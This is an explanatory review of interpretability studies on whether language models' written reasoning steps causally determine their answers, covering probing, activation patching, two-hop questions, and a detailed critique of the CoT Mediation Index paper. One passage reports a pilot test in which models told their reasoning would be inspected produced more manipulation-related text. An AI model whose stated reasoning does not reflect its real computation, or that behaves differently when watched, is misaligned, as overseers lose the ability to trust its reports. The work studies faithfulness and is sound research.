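A model that writes out its steps might still have worked out the answer beforehand. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used probes on short arithmetic problems and reported that results needing only one calculation were already readable before the written reasoning began. The final version of the work, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reversed this, reporting that every result that needed a calculation and contributed to the answer became reliably readable only during the written steps.

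In problems like "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could read the value of B with at most 50.5% accuracy and that of A with 17.9% before the reasoning began. During the reasoning, both accuracies reached 100%. Only a value that a problem stated outright, such as "B=2", was fully readable beforehand. Eight other models gave similar results, with at most 67.4% for B before the reasoning. No sum in the probe's training data appeared in its test, so memorised sums can't explain these scores.

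An accuracy of 50% still suggests that the model has some information about B early on. To test whether the model uses it, Kudo and colleagues patched states in blocks, each covering four layers (14% of this model's depth) and one equation. Patching "B=2+3" in the problem had almost no effect on the B=5 that the model wrote later, but patching the same equation in the written reasoning did change it. When the model wrote "A=1+5", the 5 depended on the "B=5" written just before it and not on the earlier "2+3", so the model apparently copied its own result instead of recalculating it. In models outside the Qwen family, the problem text also had a weak influence on B.

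This fits the experiments on direct answers. Each written result comes from a new pass through all the layers, and the next step can read that result as text, so the model never has to complete the whole chain in one pass. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps are faithful. The patches show that, for these problems, the answer depends on the written results. But the models had three worked examples of the format, and the problems were hard to solve without written steps. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77.8%. On easier questions, a model needs its written steps less, so the same test could give a different result.

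## Questions with an unstated middle step

To complete the prompt "The capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands is", the model needs two facts, that Machu Picchu is in Peru and that Peru's capital is Lima. The prompt never mentions Peru. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unstated middle answer, here Peru, the bridge entity.

Each layer runs only once per token, so the answer to the middle step must appear before the layers that need it. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up capitals only in layers 10–18. If "Peru" is available by layer 8, those layers can use it. If it first appears at layer 20, the layers that look up capitals have already run, and the model may fail even though it can answer each half of the question separately. The model can avoid this problem by writing "Peru" before it gives the final answer.

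Language models that can do each step of a two-step task often fail to do both together. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested Llama 3 models on four kinds of two-step task, considering only cases where a model could do each step separately. The smallest model failed to combine the steps in 72% of these cases, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, failed in 39%.

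### When the middle answer comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an early explanation for such failures in *Hopping Too Late*. They gave six models questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the words "the performer of", since answering those questions may not require a middle step.

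They read each state with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a separate prompt and has the model describe its contents. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, John Lennon first became readable at the song's last token at layer 8.9 on average (28% of depth), and Yoko Ono at the prompt's last token at layer 13.5 (42%). Two decoding methods and attention blocking gave the first sign of information moving between the two positions at about layer 10 (32%).

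The averages came in the same order in all six models. But the method found the bridge entity at the song's position in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, and an average doesn't show that the order holds within each question.

If a middle answer comes too late, giving it to the earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue. They used questions that a model got wrong even though it could state both facts. Depending on the model, back-patching produced the right answer in 32–66% of these cases at the song's position and in 36–62% at the last token.

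These rates probably overstate the evidence for the explanation. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs. Some repairs could be luck, and back-patching a state from an unrelated prompt would help estimate how many. Biran and colleagues also say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because you would need to know the right pair in advance.

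The middle answer appearing late may explain some failures, but not all of them. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on failed questions, three layers later than on correct ones. In Llama 2 7B, the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the middle answer appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

### Answers without a visible middle step

On some two-step tasks, the logit lens shows no middle answer at any layer. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 3B, which has 28 layers, ten worked examples followed by a new input. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the logit lens showed the English opposite before the Spanish one. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear before the year.

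Each example's score was the best reciprocal rank that the middle answer reached at any layer, where the lens's top guess counts as 1, its second guess as 1/2, and so on. The score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples, so most examples clearly either had a visible middle answer or didn't. Accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks with a visible middle answer.

The lens can miss information, so the researchers also ran a patching test. They took a state from a prompt asking for one word's opposite in German and inserted it at layer 18 (64% depth) of a prompt asking for another word's opposite in Spanish. On average, the score of the second prompt's original answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the first word's Spanish opposite rose by 0.20. The German prompt did not call for that Spanish word, so the patch probably carried the English opposite and the later layers translated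 it. Researchers have also swapped the concepts in unstated middle steps inside Claude.

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models learn some two-step tasks as a single step. A middle answer was less likely to appear in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's starting vector approximated the answer's vector well. This explained 65% of the variation between tasks, but there were only 12 tasks.

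*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. It compared the layer where the first middle answer became readable, at the subject's last token, with the layer where the final answer became readable, at the prompt's last token. The final answer became readable at an earlier layer in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions, which should not happen if the model always works through the chain in order.

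But readings from early layers are noisy. Liu and colleagues note that states from these layers can make Patchscopes produce common names, such as countries, which may match an answer by chance. On four-step questions, the final answer first appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first middle answer. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the gap shrank to 0.2 layers with one version of the filter and 0.8 with another.

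It is also unclear whether Llama uses these early answers. Corrupting early states at the end of the prompt did much less damage than corrupting states at the subject. The opposite was true in GPT-J, a weaker model, so it may rely more on quick associations between the question and the answer.

### Fifteen tasks with two parts

The steps in a task can be operations as well as facts. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 15 two-step tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word and capitalising it ("fast" becomes "Slow"), or picking the last country in a list and naming its capital. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a new input, without any middle answers. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

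In their first experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If the block starts too low, the model cannot identify the task. If it starts high enough, the model has already extracted the information it needs. When the block started between these points, the models often gave a middle answer, such as "slow" instead of "Slow". As the starting layer moved up, middle answers became rarer and final answers more common, so the two curves crossed in an X. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models extract the rule for the first step at a lower layer than the rule for the second.

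They plot these crossings for each task but don't list the layers. The only layer range they give in numbers comes from a separate test on 69 longer instructions, where they blocked attention to the user's requirements instead. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance with format requirements, such as producing JSON, rose sharply between layers 17 and 20 (61–71% of the model's depth). Compliance with requirements about content and tone rose gradually, with no clear layer at which the model had processed them.

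Blocking the examples shows when a model has learned what to do, which may be well before it carries out the task. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to look at the execution. In the task that turns "France" into "paris", the capitalised "Paris" was prominent in the middle layers, and the lower-case version overtook it in later layers. They report the same pattern across their tasks, but they didn't patch these middle answers, so this evidence shows that the answers are readable, not that the model uses them.

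Their third experiment tested whether the model represents the two steps separately. They averaged the last token's state over many two-step prompts, inserted it into a prompt for just one of the steps with no examples, and checked whether the model performed that step. They scored the effect as a strength, where 1 means the inserted state helped as much as five examples would and 0 means it didn't help. They tried every layer and kept the best result. The table gives the range over the four models for five of the tasks.

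| Task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.26–0.92 | 0.03–0.35 |
| Opposite, then French | 0.53–0.92 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.87–0.96 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Last item in a list, then capitalise | 0.12–0.56 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Last landmark in a list, then its country | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 |

Yang and colleagues give an average of 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B, but that covers six selected tasks. Over all 15, the average is 0.60.

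The high second-step scores in the list tasks are weak evidence of separate parts. The test prompt for "capitalise" has only one word, so picking the last item changes nothing, and a state that represents the whole task would also pass. The first-step scores for landmarks are more convincing, because a state that represented the whole task would often produce the country's name in French, which would count as wrong.

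Scores near zero mark tasks where the method found only one of the two steps. In all four models, it found no usable "translate into French" step after "landmark's country", and almost no usable "pick the last item" step before "landmark's country". The models may still do the two steps separately. A state taken from landmark prompts could push a model towards naming countries, which would spoil its translation of ordinary words. The score also doesn't show which step comes first, because it keeps only the best layer.

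### Models trained with and without written steps

Writing out the steps may change which layers matter. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. Some learned to give only the answer, and others to write the steps first. The test questions were about entities the models had seen only in single facts, never in combined questions.

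Both kinds of model could pick the largest or smallest of three values (96% accuracy with written steps, 91% without). The written steps made a much larger difference for sorting three entities (92% against 18%) and for following a chain of two facts (100% against 0%).

The team then ran causal tracing, corrupting the input by swapping a token instead of adding noise. They copied one state at a time from the corrupted run into the clean run and measured how much less likely the right answer became. On the comparison and sorting tasks, patches to the answer-only models had a strong effect in layers 1–7 (8–58% of depth) that faded in higher layers, while the models with written steps showed no clear pattern. On two-fact chains, the model with written steps depended most on states in the middle and upper layers. This result has no comparison because the answer-only model had failed that task.

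The fading effect in the answer-only models is consistent with a handover. The comparison task is better evidence for this than the sorting task, because the sorting model was usually wrong. The absence of the pattern in models that write out their steps is harder to interpret. Once a model has written down the values, it may be able to retrieve each one from its own text or by looking up the fact again. Corrupting one state would then have little effect, even if the model normally uses what it wrote.

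Pengmei and colleagues also followed the models during training. For a while, the models often gave a right answer after writing wrong steps. This mismatch later disappeared, though it took longer on harder tasks. Even when the steps and the answer are both right, the answer may not have come from the steps.

### If-then rules and "all" rules

Different logical rules might also use different layers. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They replaced the state of one word in a rule, such as "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy", with the state of another word from a different prompt. They then counted how often the model answered as if the prompt had contained the new word.

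For if-then rules, this worked about 50% of the time in the first layer of GPT-2 small, but only about 5% of the time by layer 6, halfway through the model. The drop came around layer 4 in a DeepSeek model (under 20% of the way through) and around layer 7 in a Gemma model (just under 40%). For rules such as "All blue things are nice", the success rate never fell below about 40% at any layer of any model. Chauhan and colleagues take this to mean that the models keep returning to the word throughout their layers.

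That conclusion doesn't follow. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry a change from that word to the answer, so any match there would have occurred without the patch. In the DeepSeek and Gemma models, the rate was constant across layers, which suggests the patch had no effect at any layer. With only three possible answers (true, false and unknown), many coincidental matches are likely.

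Chauhan and colleagues also swapped whole layers, replacing all the states at one layer with those from another and measuring the change in the right answer's logit. Layers were more interchangeable for "all" rules than for if-then rules. This test measures how well a model copes with misplaced states, which could depend on how easy the question is. They call their explanations speculative and say that the results of the word swaps may reflect grammar instead of reasoning.

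### What determines the layer

Where a step happens could depend on the token position, the model, the kind of operation or the number of steps. The evidence is strongest for token position, because Biran and colleagues read the same middle answer at two positions in the same set of questions. In Llama 3 8B, that answer first appeared at layer 8.9 (28%) at the song's name and at layer 14.3 (45%) at the last token. The model, operation and number of steps were the same, although the method didn't succeed on exactly the same questions at both positions.

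The depth at which the middle answer appears also varies between models. With the same question templates, it first appeared at the song's position 14% of the way through the layers in Pythia 12B and 34% of the way through in Llama 3 70B. The models differ in size, training data and architecture, and each had its own filtered set of questions, so it's unclear which difference is responsible.

The kind of operation seems to affect whether a separate middle step appears. The film and Spanish tasks used the same model, prompt format and number of steps, but a middle answer appeared in only one of them. This doesn't show that each operation has its own fixed layers.

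The tasks in "Internal Chain-of-Thought" could test that, because four operations come first in some tasks and second in others. For example, finding an opposite is the first step in turning "fast" into "Slow" but the second step when the model must first pick the adjective from a list. Opposites should appear at the same depth in both tasks if the operation determines the layer, but later in the second task if the order does. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison. The comparison would also need patches at a fixed token position to show where the model uses the opposite.

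The evidence is weakest on the number of steps. Liu and colleagues varied this number, but their longer questions also involved different facts, and the models answered fewer of them correctly. A cleaner test would extend a single chain, from Machu Picchu's country to that country's capital and then to the river running through it, and patch "Peru" at the same position each time.

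## The chain-of-thought mediation index and its reasoning windows

Patching a single number in a written step works well for short sums, where the researcher knows which number the next step should use. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore proposed a score for many kinds of questions, the CoT (chain-of-thought) Mediation Index, or CMI, in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (February 2026). The CMI compares patches to reasoning tokens with patches to other tokens. A second version of the paper, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), covers more models and gives a more cautious interpretation of low scores.

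Both versions report narrow bands of layers, called "reasoning windows", in which the reasoning tokens affect the answer. They also report near-total bypass, where the answer seems not to depend on the written reasoning. Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, mostly because of what the prompts contain.

### Calculating the index

The method needs two prompts for each question. The long prompt has some reasoning text between the question and the answer, and the short prompt goes straight from the question to the answer. The procedure in the second version is:

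1. Run the model on both prompts and save its states at every layer.
2. Find the positions of the reasoning tokens in the long prompt.
3. Run the long prompt again. At one layer, overwrite the states at those positions with the states that the short prompt has at the same layer and the same positions, then let the later layers continue.
4. Measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. This is the CoT drop. If the patch makes the answer more likely, the drop counts as zero.
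5. Do the same with an equally large random set of other positions, by default eight times, and average the results. This is the control drop.
6. Combine the two drops into a score for that layer, then move on to the next layer.

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so a drop of 0.69 means that the answer has become half as likely. The score is:

CMI = (CoT drop − control drop) / (CoT drop + control drop)

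If the formula gives a negative result, the CMI is set to 0. The CMI is also 0 if the drops add up to less than 0.0001. If they add up to more than that but less than 0.001, the formula divides by 0.001 instead of by their sum. A layer's bypass is 1 − CMI. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues treat peaks or bands in the resulting layer profile as candidate reasoning windows and describe this as a heuristic.

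Subtracting the control drop is supposed to remove the damage that patching would do anywhere in the prompt. Dividing by the sum puts every layer on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards the size of the effect. The drops below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them with the formula.

| CoT drop | Control drop | CMI | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.0002 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
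| 0.002 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A drop of 0.002 lowers an answer's probability from 60% to 59.88%, yet it gets the highest possible score if the control drop is zero. A drop of 3 makes the answer 20 times less likely, but with a control drop of 1 the score is only 0.5. In the last row, patching the reasoning does just as much damage, but the bypass score is 1.0 because patching other tokens is equally harmful. CMI therefore measures what share of the damage is specific to the reasoning tokens. Readers also need the drops themselves to know whether the damage was large. The paper plots CoT drops for one of its three datasets, but its tables contain only the index.

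Log-probability is also a problem because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it hardly changes once the right answer is the model's top guess. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 12 logits. A patch that cuts the lead to 10 lowers the log-probability by only 0.00004, which is below the first floor, so the CMI is 0. If the patch instead cuts a lead of 2 logits to zero, the drop is 0.57, and with a control drop of zero the CMI is 1. The patch removes two logits in both cases, so confident models can score lower than unsure ones for reasons unrelated to how they use the text.

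### Prompts of different lengths

Step 3 copies states between the same positions in the two prompts, but those positions hold different text after the question. Suppose the question takes up positions 1–12. In the short prompt, positions 13–16 contain "Final answer: Yes". In the long prompt, the reasoning starts at position 13 and runs for 40 tokens. The patch replaces the states of the first four reasoning tokens with those of "Final answer: Yes", which include the answer itself. This might make "Yes" more likely, in which case the CoT drop and the CMI are both zero.

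The short prompt has no states for the other 36 reasoning tokens, and the paper does not explain what happens to those tokens. If the code leaves them unchanged, most of the reasoning remains after the patch, so a low score would be expected.

A different problem is that many of the control patches have no effect. Both prompts begin with the same question, and attention only moves information forwards, so the states at the question's tokens are the same in both runs and swapping them changes nothing. The remaining control positions come after the reasoning, where the short prompt has usually already ended. These ineffective patches push the control drop towards zero, and a CoT drop of 0.001 is then enough for a CMI of 1.

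In the experiments that swapped one landmark for another, both prompts had the same number of tokens, so every position had a clear counterpart. Positions in runs with and without reasoning can't be matched as exactly, but there are better ways to align them. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, had a small Qwen model end both kinds of run with the phrase "The answer is". They took the outputs of attention heads at the reasoning tokens and inserted them into the direct-answer run right after that phrase. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching a selected set together moved the direct answer towards the one with reasoning, while patching in random activations did not. The experiment can't replace the CMI, because it tests whether states from the reasoning can change a direct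 answer, but it does make clear which positions correspond.

It is also unclear how the CMI code scores the answer, which matters because both prompts already contain it. There is no problem if the code measures the probability of the answer's tokens where they already appear in the prompt, but if it adds the answer again after the prompt, the model could just copy it. The paper's formulas, which condition the answer on the whole prompt, don't settle which method the code uses.

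Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe two checks on their method. One replaces the reasoning states with random noise, and the other makes the reasoning span one token longer or shorter at each end. They report no scores for either. The noise check would also be hard to interpret. They expect it to give a low CMI if the method works, but noise destroys the reasoning too, so it should give a high CMI if the answer depends on the reasoning.

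### The pilot

In the first version of their paper, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied the index to one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on eight prompts. They report that many question-answering items had a CMI of about 0, while some logic problems scored higher. The maximum was 0.56 according to the abstract, but the paper's text and table give different maximums. They also found reasoning windows that varied with the task, even where the mean over layers was low.

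Eight prompts are not enough to establish a difference between types of task, because each type has only a few questions. A difference in format could produce the same result. For instance, if one type of prompt has longer reasoning text, the patch misaligns more of it.

The pilot also included a behavioural test. When the prompt told a model that someone would inspect its reasoning, a score for signs of manipulation in the text rose by an average of 5.10 points. But according to the second version, the prompt also instructed the model to bring up its evaluators and its strategy. The score is partly based on a search for such language, so following the instruction would raise it.

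### Eleven models on yes-or-no questions

The main experiment in the second version uses StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps. To answer a typical one, whether Aristotle used a laptop, you need to know when he lived and when laptops appeared. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues ran the first 20 questions in their file through 11 models. They count a layer as active if its average CMI over the prompts is above zero, so a single prompt can make a layer active.

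The last column of the table counts the layer-prompt pairs with a CMI above zero. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper. For example, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, which makes 720 pairs, and the reported 0.14% of 720 is one. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers listed | Mean CMI | Active layers | Scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 32 | 0.1230 | 0–31 | 173 of 640 |
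| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32 | 0.0820 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 | 81 of 640 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.0555 | 0–8, 26, 27 | 46 of 560 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 36 | 0.0452 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 | 37 of 720 |
| DialoGPT-large | 36 | 0.0137 | 0–2 | 14 of 720 |
| phi-2 | 32 | 0.0107 | 29–31 | 17 of 640 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 0.0107 | 29–31 | 17 of 640 |
| phi-1_5 | 24 | 0.0092 | 21, 22 | 6 of 480 |
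| phi-4 | 40 | 0.0065 | 3–5, 38 | 6 of 800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.0014 | 33 | 1 of 720 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.0000 | none | 0 of 720 |

At least the row for Qwen3-0.6B is wrong. It shows the model as active in layers 29–31, but the model has only 28 layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The results are identical to those for phi-2, so the row is probably a copy. This matters because the paper uses Qwen3-0.6B as its main example of a model with a late window, in contrast to the early window of DialoGPT-large.

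The row for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is also suspicious. The table lists 36 layers, but the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 32 for the closely related phi-3-mini. The reported share of active layers, 5.14%, works out to a whole number of scores with 36 layers but not with 32, so the results may come from a different model.

The claim that reasoning windows are typically narrow holds for only some models in the table. In the four models with the highest mean CMI, 39% to 100% of the layers are active. The narrow windows all belong to models with very few scores above zero. For Qwen3-8B, the "window" is one layer on one prompt. The model's mean CMI of 0.0014 implies that this score was close to the maximum of 1.0, and a CoT drop of 0.001 could have produced it.

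DialoGPT-large is a chatbot model that Microsoft released in 2019. Its 14 scores above zero all fall in the first three layers (0–6% of depth), and phi-2's 17 all fall in the last three (91–97%). Such clusters are very unlikely to be chance, so these windows must have a systematic cause.

For DialoGPT-large, an early handover is a plausible cause. The window would then show the layers where other positions read the text, and the model may still use that information in any of the other 33 layers.

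The same explanation doesn't work for phi-2, because its window includes layer 31, the final one. As with the word swaps in logical rules, a change to an earlier token at the final layer can't affect the answer. A score above zero is possible there only if the patched positions include the one that predicts the answer, or if the layer numbering or the arithmetic is wrong. Five other rows, including the two doubtful ones, list the final layer as active.

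It is unclear which tokens in these prompts count as reasoning, so the patched positions may well include the end of the prompt. The long StrategyQA prompt contains the question, supporting material from the dataset (facts, smaller questions and evidence), the line "Let's think step by step." and the answer. The reasoning span could be all of the supporting material or only the "step by step" line. If the code can't find the span, it uses the last few tokens of the prompt, which would include the answer or the words just before it.

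The meaning of the scores depends on which tokens the span covers. If it covers the facts, CMI measures how much the model relies on information it was given. If it covers only the "step by step" line, CMI measures the effect of a stock phrase. If the code used the last few tokens, a late window just reflects the model preparing its output, like the effect Meng and colleagues found at the last token of a factual prompt.

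### Training, size and mixtures of experts

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report that Phi-4-mini-reasoning has a mean CMI almost 13 times that of phi-4, even though phi-4 is nearly four times as large. Training for reasoning may be responsible, as they suggest, but the two models also differ in size and architecture. A fairer test would compare the small model before and after its reasoning training.

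The Qwen3 models in the same table are evidence against this explanation. They were also trained for reasoning, according to the Qwen Team, and can work in a thinking mode. Qwen3-1.7B scores fairly high, at 0.0555, but Qwen3-8B scores 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scores 0. So reasoning training alone doesn't produce a high CMI on these prompts.

Model size doesn't predict the score either. Among the Qwen3 models with usable rows, the smallest has the highest CMI. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful to their reasoning. Alternatively, larger models may assign higher probability to their yes or no answers, especially when the prompt includes the relevant facts, making their drops too small to register. The raw log-probabilities for each prompt would help decide between these explanations.

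Qwen3-4B scored zero because, for every layer and prompt, either the two drops together were below 0.0001 or the control patches did at least as much damage as the reasoning patches. On another task, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched steps that Qwen3-4B had written and got the answer they predicted in 76.9% of cases. The model clearly can depend on its written reasoning, so the zero reflects the StrategyQA prompts or the method.

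Phi-mini-MoE-instruct had the highest score. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP consists of several separate networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. It was active in every layer, and on an average prompt about nine of its 32 layers had a score above zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that routing lets such models take in the reasoning a little at a time at many depths, while ordinary models do it in a narrow band. But they tested only one mixture-of-experts model. The router might also make the model more sensitive to patches in general, since a small change in a state can send a token to different experts. Holding the choice of experts fixed during the patch could separate the two explanations.

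### Maths problems with a worked solution

The paper's best evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, because its long prompts contain a full worked solution. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested DialoGPT-large on 20 problems. The mean CMI was 0 on five problems and at least 0.5 on eight, with a maximum of 0.868. The average over all 20 was 0.371, about 27 times the same model's average on StrategyQA.

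If these scores are averages over all 36 layers, as the label suggests, most are too high to come from a narrow window. Three active layers out of 36 could produce a mean of at most 0.083, and 13 of the 20 problems score higher. The problem that scored 0.868 must have had a positive CMI in at least 32 layers. So the model with the clearest early window usually doesn't show one on the only task with real written reasoning. However, the control patches are weak here too, so tiny drops may produce high scores at many layers.

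The paper also reports that problems needing more computation tend to have a higher CMI. It measures difficulty by the log-probability of the correct answer, which is fairly low (−16.9) for the problem with the highest CMI. But across all 20 problems, the correlation between CMI and this measure of difficulty is only about 0.13, far too weak to be meaningful with so few cases. The second-hardest problem by this measure (−19.2) has a CMI of 0. The number of calculation steps could still be related to CMI, but the table doesn't list it.

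Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe the five problems with a score of 0 as cases where the model got the right answer without using its reasoning. But DialoGPT-large probably didn't get these answers right on its own. The paper defines the log-probabilities as those the model assigns to the correct answer given the question. The highest is −4.8, a probability of 0.8%, and the lowest is equivalent to less than one in three billion. The paper marks all 20 answers as correct, but "correct" is a field in the data file, so the mark may not describe the model's output.

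The solutions and the supporting text in the StrategyQA prompts also come from the data file rather than from the model. The experiments therefore test whether a model uses text it is given. A model could ignore a solution from a dataset and still rely on one it wrote itself, or the reverse.

A high score on GSM8K could also arise without reasoning. A worked solution usually ends with the final number, so the model can copy the answer from the last line. Patching that line would then lower the answer's probability, even if the earlier steps made no difference. Patching each line separately would test this explanation.

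### Bypass without any reasoning to bypass

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues scored the true answer and the popular false answer to each of the first ten questions. Of the 20 scores, 17 were exactly 0 and the highest was 0.0092. They call this near-total bypass and warn that written reasoning may be unfaithful even when the answer is right.

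But the long prompt for TruthfulQA contains only the question, the line "Let's think step by step." and the answer, so the model has no written reasoning to use or ignore. The scores show at most that this line had little effect on the probability of an answer the experimenters supplied. The short prompt also leaves out "Final answer:", so the two prompts differ by more than that line.

It isn't clear which experiment produced these scores. The first version labels them as noise patching, while the second version gives the same scores without that label and describes a method that patches in states from the short prompt. Noise and prompt-based patches can give quite different profiles, as the earlier experiments on factual recall showed. If the first version's label is right, the second version's description of its method doesn't apply to this table.

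The paper draws two further conclusions from the TruthfulQA results. On one question, the false answer had a CMI of 0.0092 and the true answer 0.0015. The paper takes this as a hint that the model's computation served more to justify a misconception than to correct it. But both scores are close to zero, and because the index measures a share rather than the absolute size of an effect, the higher score may even go with the smaller effect. The paper also notes that the model sometimes gave the false answer a much higher probability than the true one, which happened on six of the ten questions. But the answers are whole phrases or sentences, and each extra word lowers the total log-probability, so without a correction for length the comparison may just favor the shorter answer.

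### Which claims survive

The most useful claim in the second version is that an early handover can produce a CMI of 0 in later layers even though the reasoning affected the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues therefore warn that a low score at some layer may point to complete bypass, "but not necessarily so".

The rest of the paper isn't always consistent with this warning. According to its limitations section, a low CMI indicates that the relevant computation doesn't run through the reasoning tokens, and its appendix on TruthfulQA describes the answers as functionally independent of the reasoning. Neither claim follows if other positions may have already received information from the reasoning in earlier layers. To support the claim that the model bypasses its reasoning, patches would have to replace all of the reasoning and still have no effect, even in the lowest layers, before other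 positions can receive that information.

The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that reasoning text affects the answer at different depths in different models. The scores for DialoGPT-large and phi-2 cluster at opposite ends of the stack on the same 20 questions. But given the doubts about the patched positions, the late cluster may have nothing to do with reasoning. The early cluster is easier to believe, but it doesn't seem to carry over to maths problems.

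There is also some evidence that a supplied solution affects DialoGPT-large. On 15 of the 20 maths problems, patching the solution did more damage than patching other tokens in at least some layers. How much damage it did is unknown.

The comparisons between kinds of model are still hypotheses, since each rests on one or two models and 20 prompts. The bypass result on TruthfulQA fails because the prompts contain no reasoning. None of the main results is about faithfulness in the usual sense, because the models were reading text from a dataset.

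Most of these problems look fixable, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues have published their code. A repeat of the experiment could let each model write its own reasoning, then patch in states from a different reasoning text of the same length, so that every position has a counterpart. Control patches would need to change tokens that differ between the two runs. Reporting both drops next to each CMI would show whether a score of 1.0 comes from an answer that became 20 times less likely or one whose probability fell by a tenth of a percent.

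## Replacing written steps with altered ones

The CMI measures how much worse an answer gets when a patch changes the reasoning tokens. That damage alone doesn't show what the model took from those tokens, because the patch might have removed the content of a step or just disturbed the text that follows. In experiments from September 2026, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patches that should lead to one particular wrong answer. If the model gives exactly that answer, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because it could just as well have led to any other name in the prompt, or to nonsense.

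### One altered step

The questions use made-up names, so a model can't know the answers from training. Here is an invented example in the same style:

- The mentor of Dovu is Kelpa.
- The rival of Kelpa is Sarn.
- The guard of Sarn is Molti.
- The guard of Pryd is Wexo.

The model has to find the guard of the rival of the mentor of Dovu and write down each step. A correct run goes "Step 1: Kelpa. Step 2: Sarn. Step 3: Molti. Answer: Molti." To test whether the answer depends on step 2, the researchers would do the following:

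1. Change one fact in the prompt, so that the rival of Kelpa is Pryd. The model now writes "Pryd" in step 2 and answers "Wexo". Save its states at the tokens of "Pryd".
2. Go back to the original prompt and the original reasoning, up to the end of "Sarn". At one layer, overwrite the states at "Sarn" with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue from there, and check whether it answers "Wexo".

The text of step 2 still contains "Sarn", and the prompt still gives Sarn as Kelpa's rival. To answer "Wexo", the model would normally have to take Pryd from the patched states and look up Pryd's guard. If it does, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count the step as causally load-bearing. If it answers "Molti", the patch had no effect, and any other answer counts as disruption. A test that checked only whether the patch made the answer wrong would not distinguish "Wexo" from a random wrong name.

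The patch needs to directly influence only the next step. Once the model has written "Step 3: Wexo", the later steps can follow from that text. At the last step, the model only has to copy the altered name, because that name is the predicted answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane wrote 50 questions for each length from two to six steps, for a total of 250 questions and 1,000 steps to alter. They used only the runs in which a model gave the right answer in the right format. Qwen3-4B did so on 224 questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 120.

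### How often the answer follows the altered step

The main results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, use patches at layer 8 (22% of depth).

| What the researchers changed | Changed to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| States at the written step | 76.9% |
| States at a random position elsewhere | 11.3% |
| States at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| States after the model had given its answer | 0% |
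| The name in the written text | 88.2% |

The figure for random positions is above zero, perhaps because a trace of the altered name anywhere in the text sometimes makes the model follow the other chain. A few of the flips at the written step may have the same cause. Still, the gap of more than 65 points is strong evidence that the model takes the name from the step where it wrote it.

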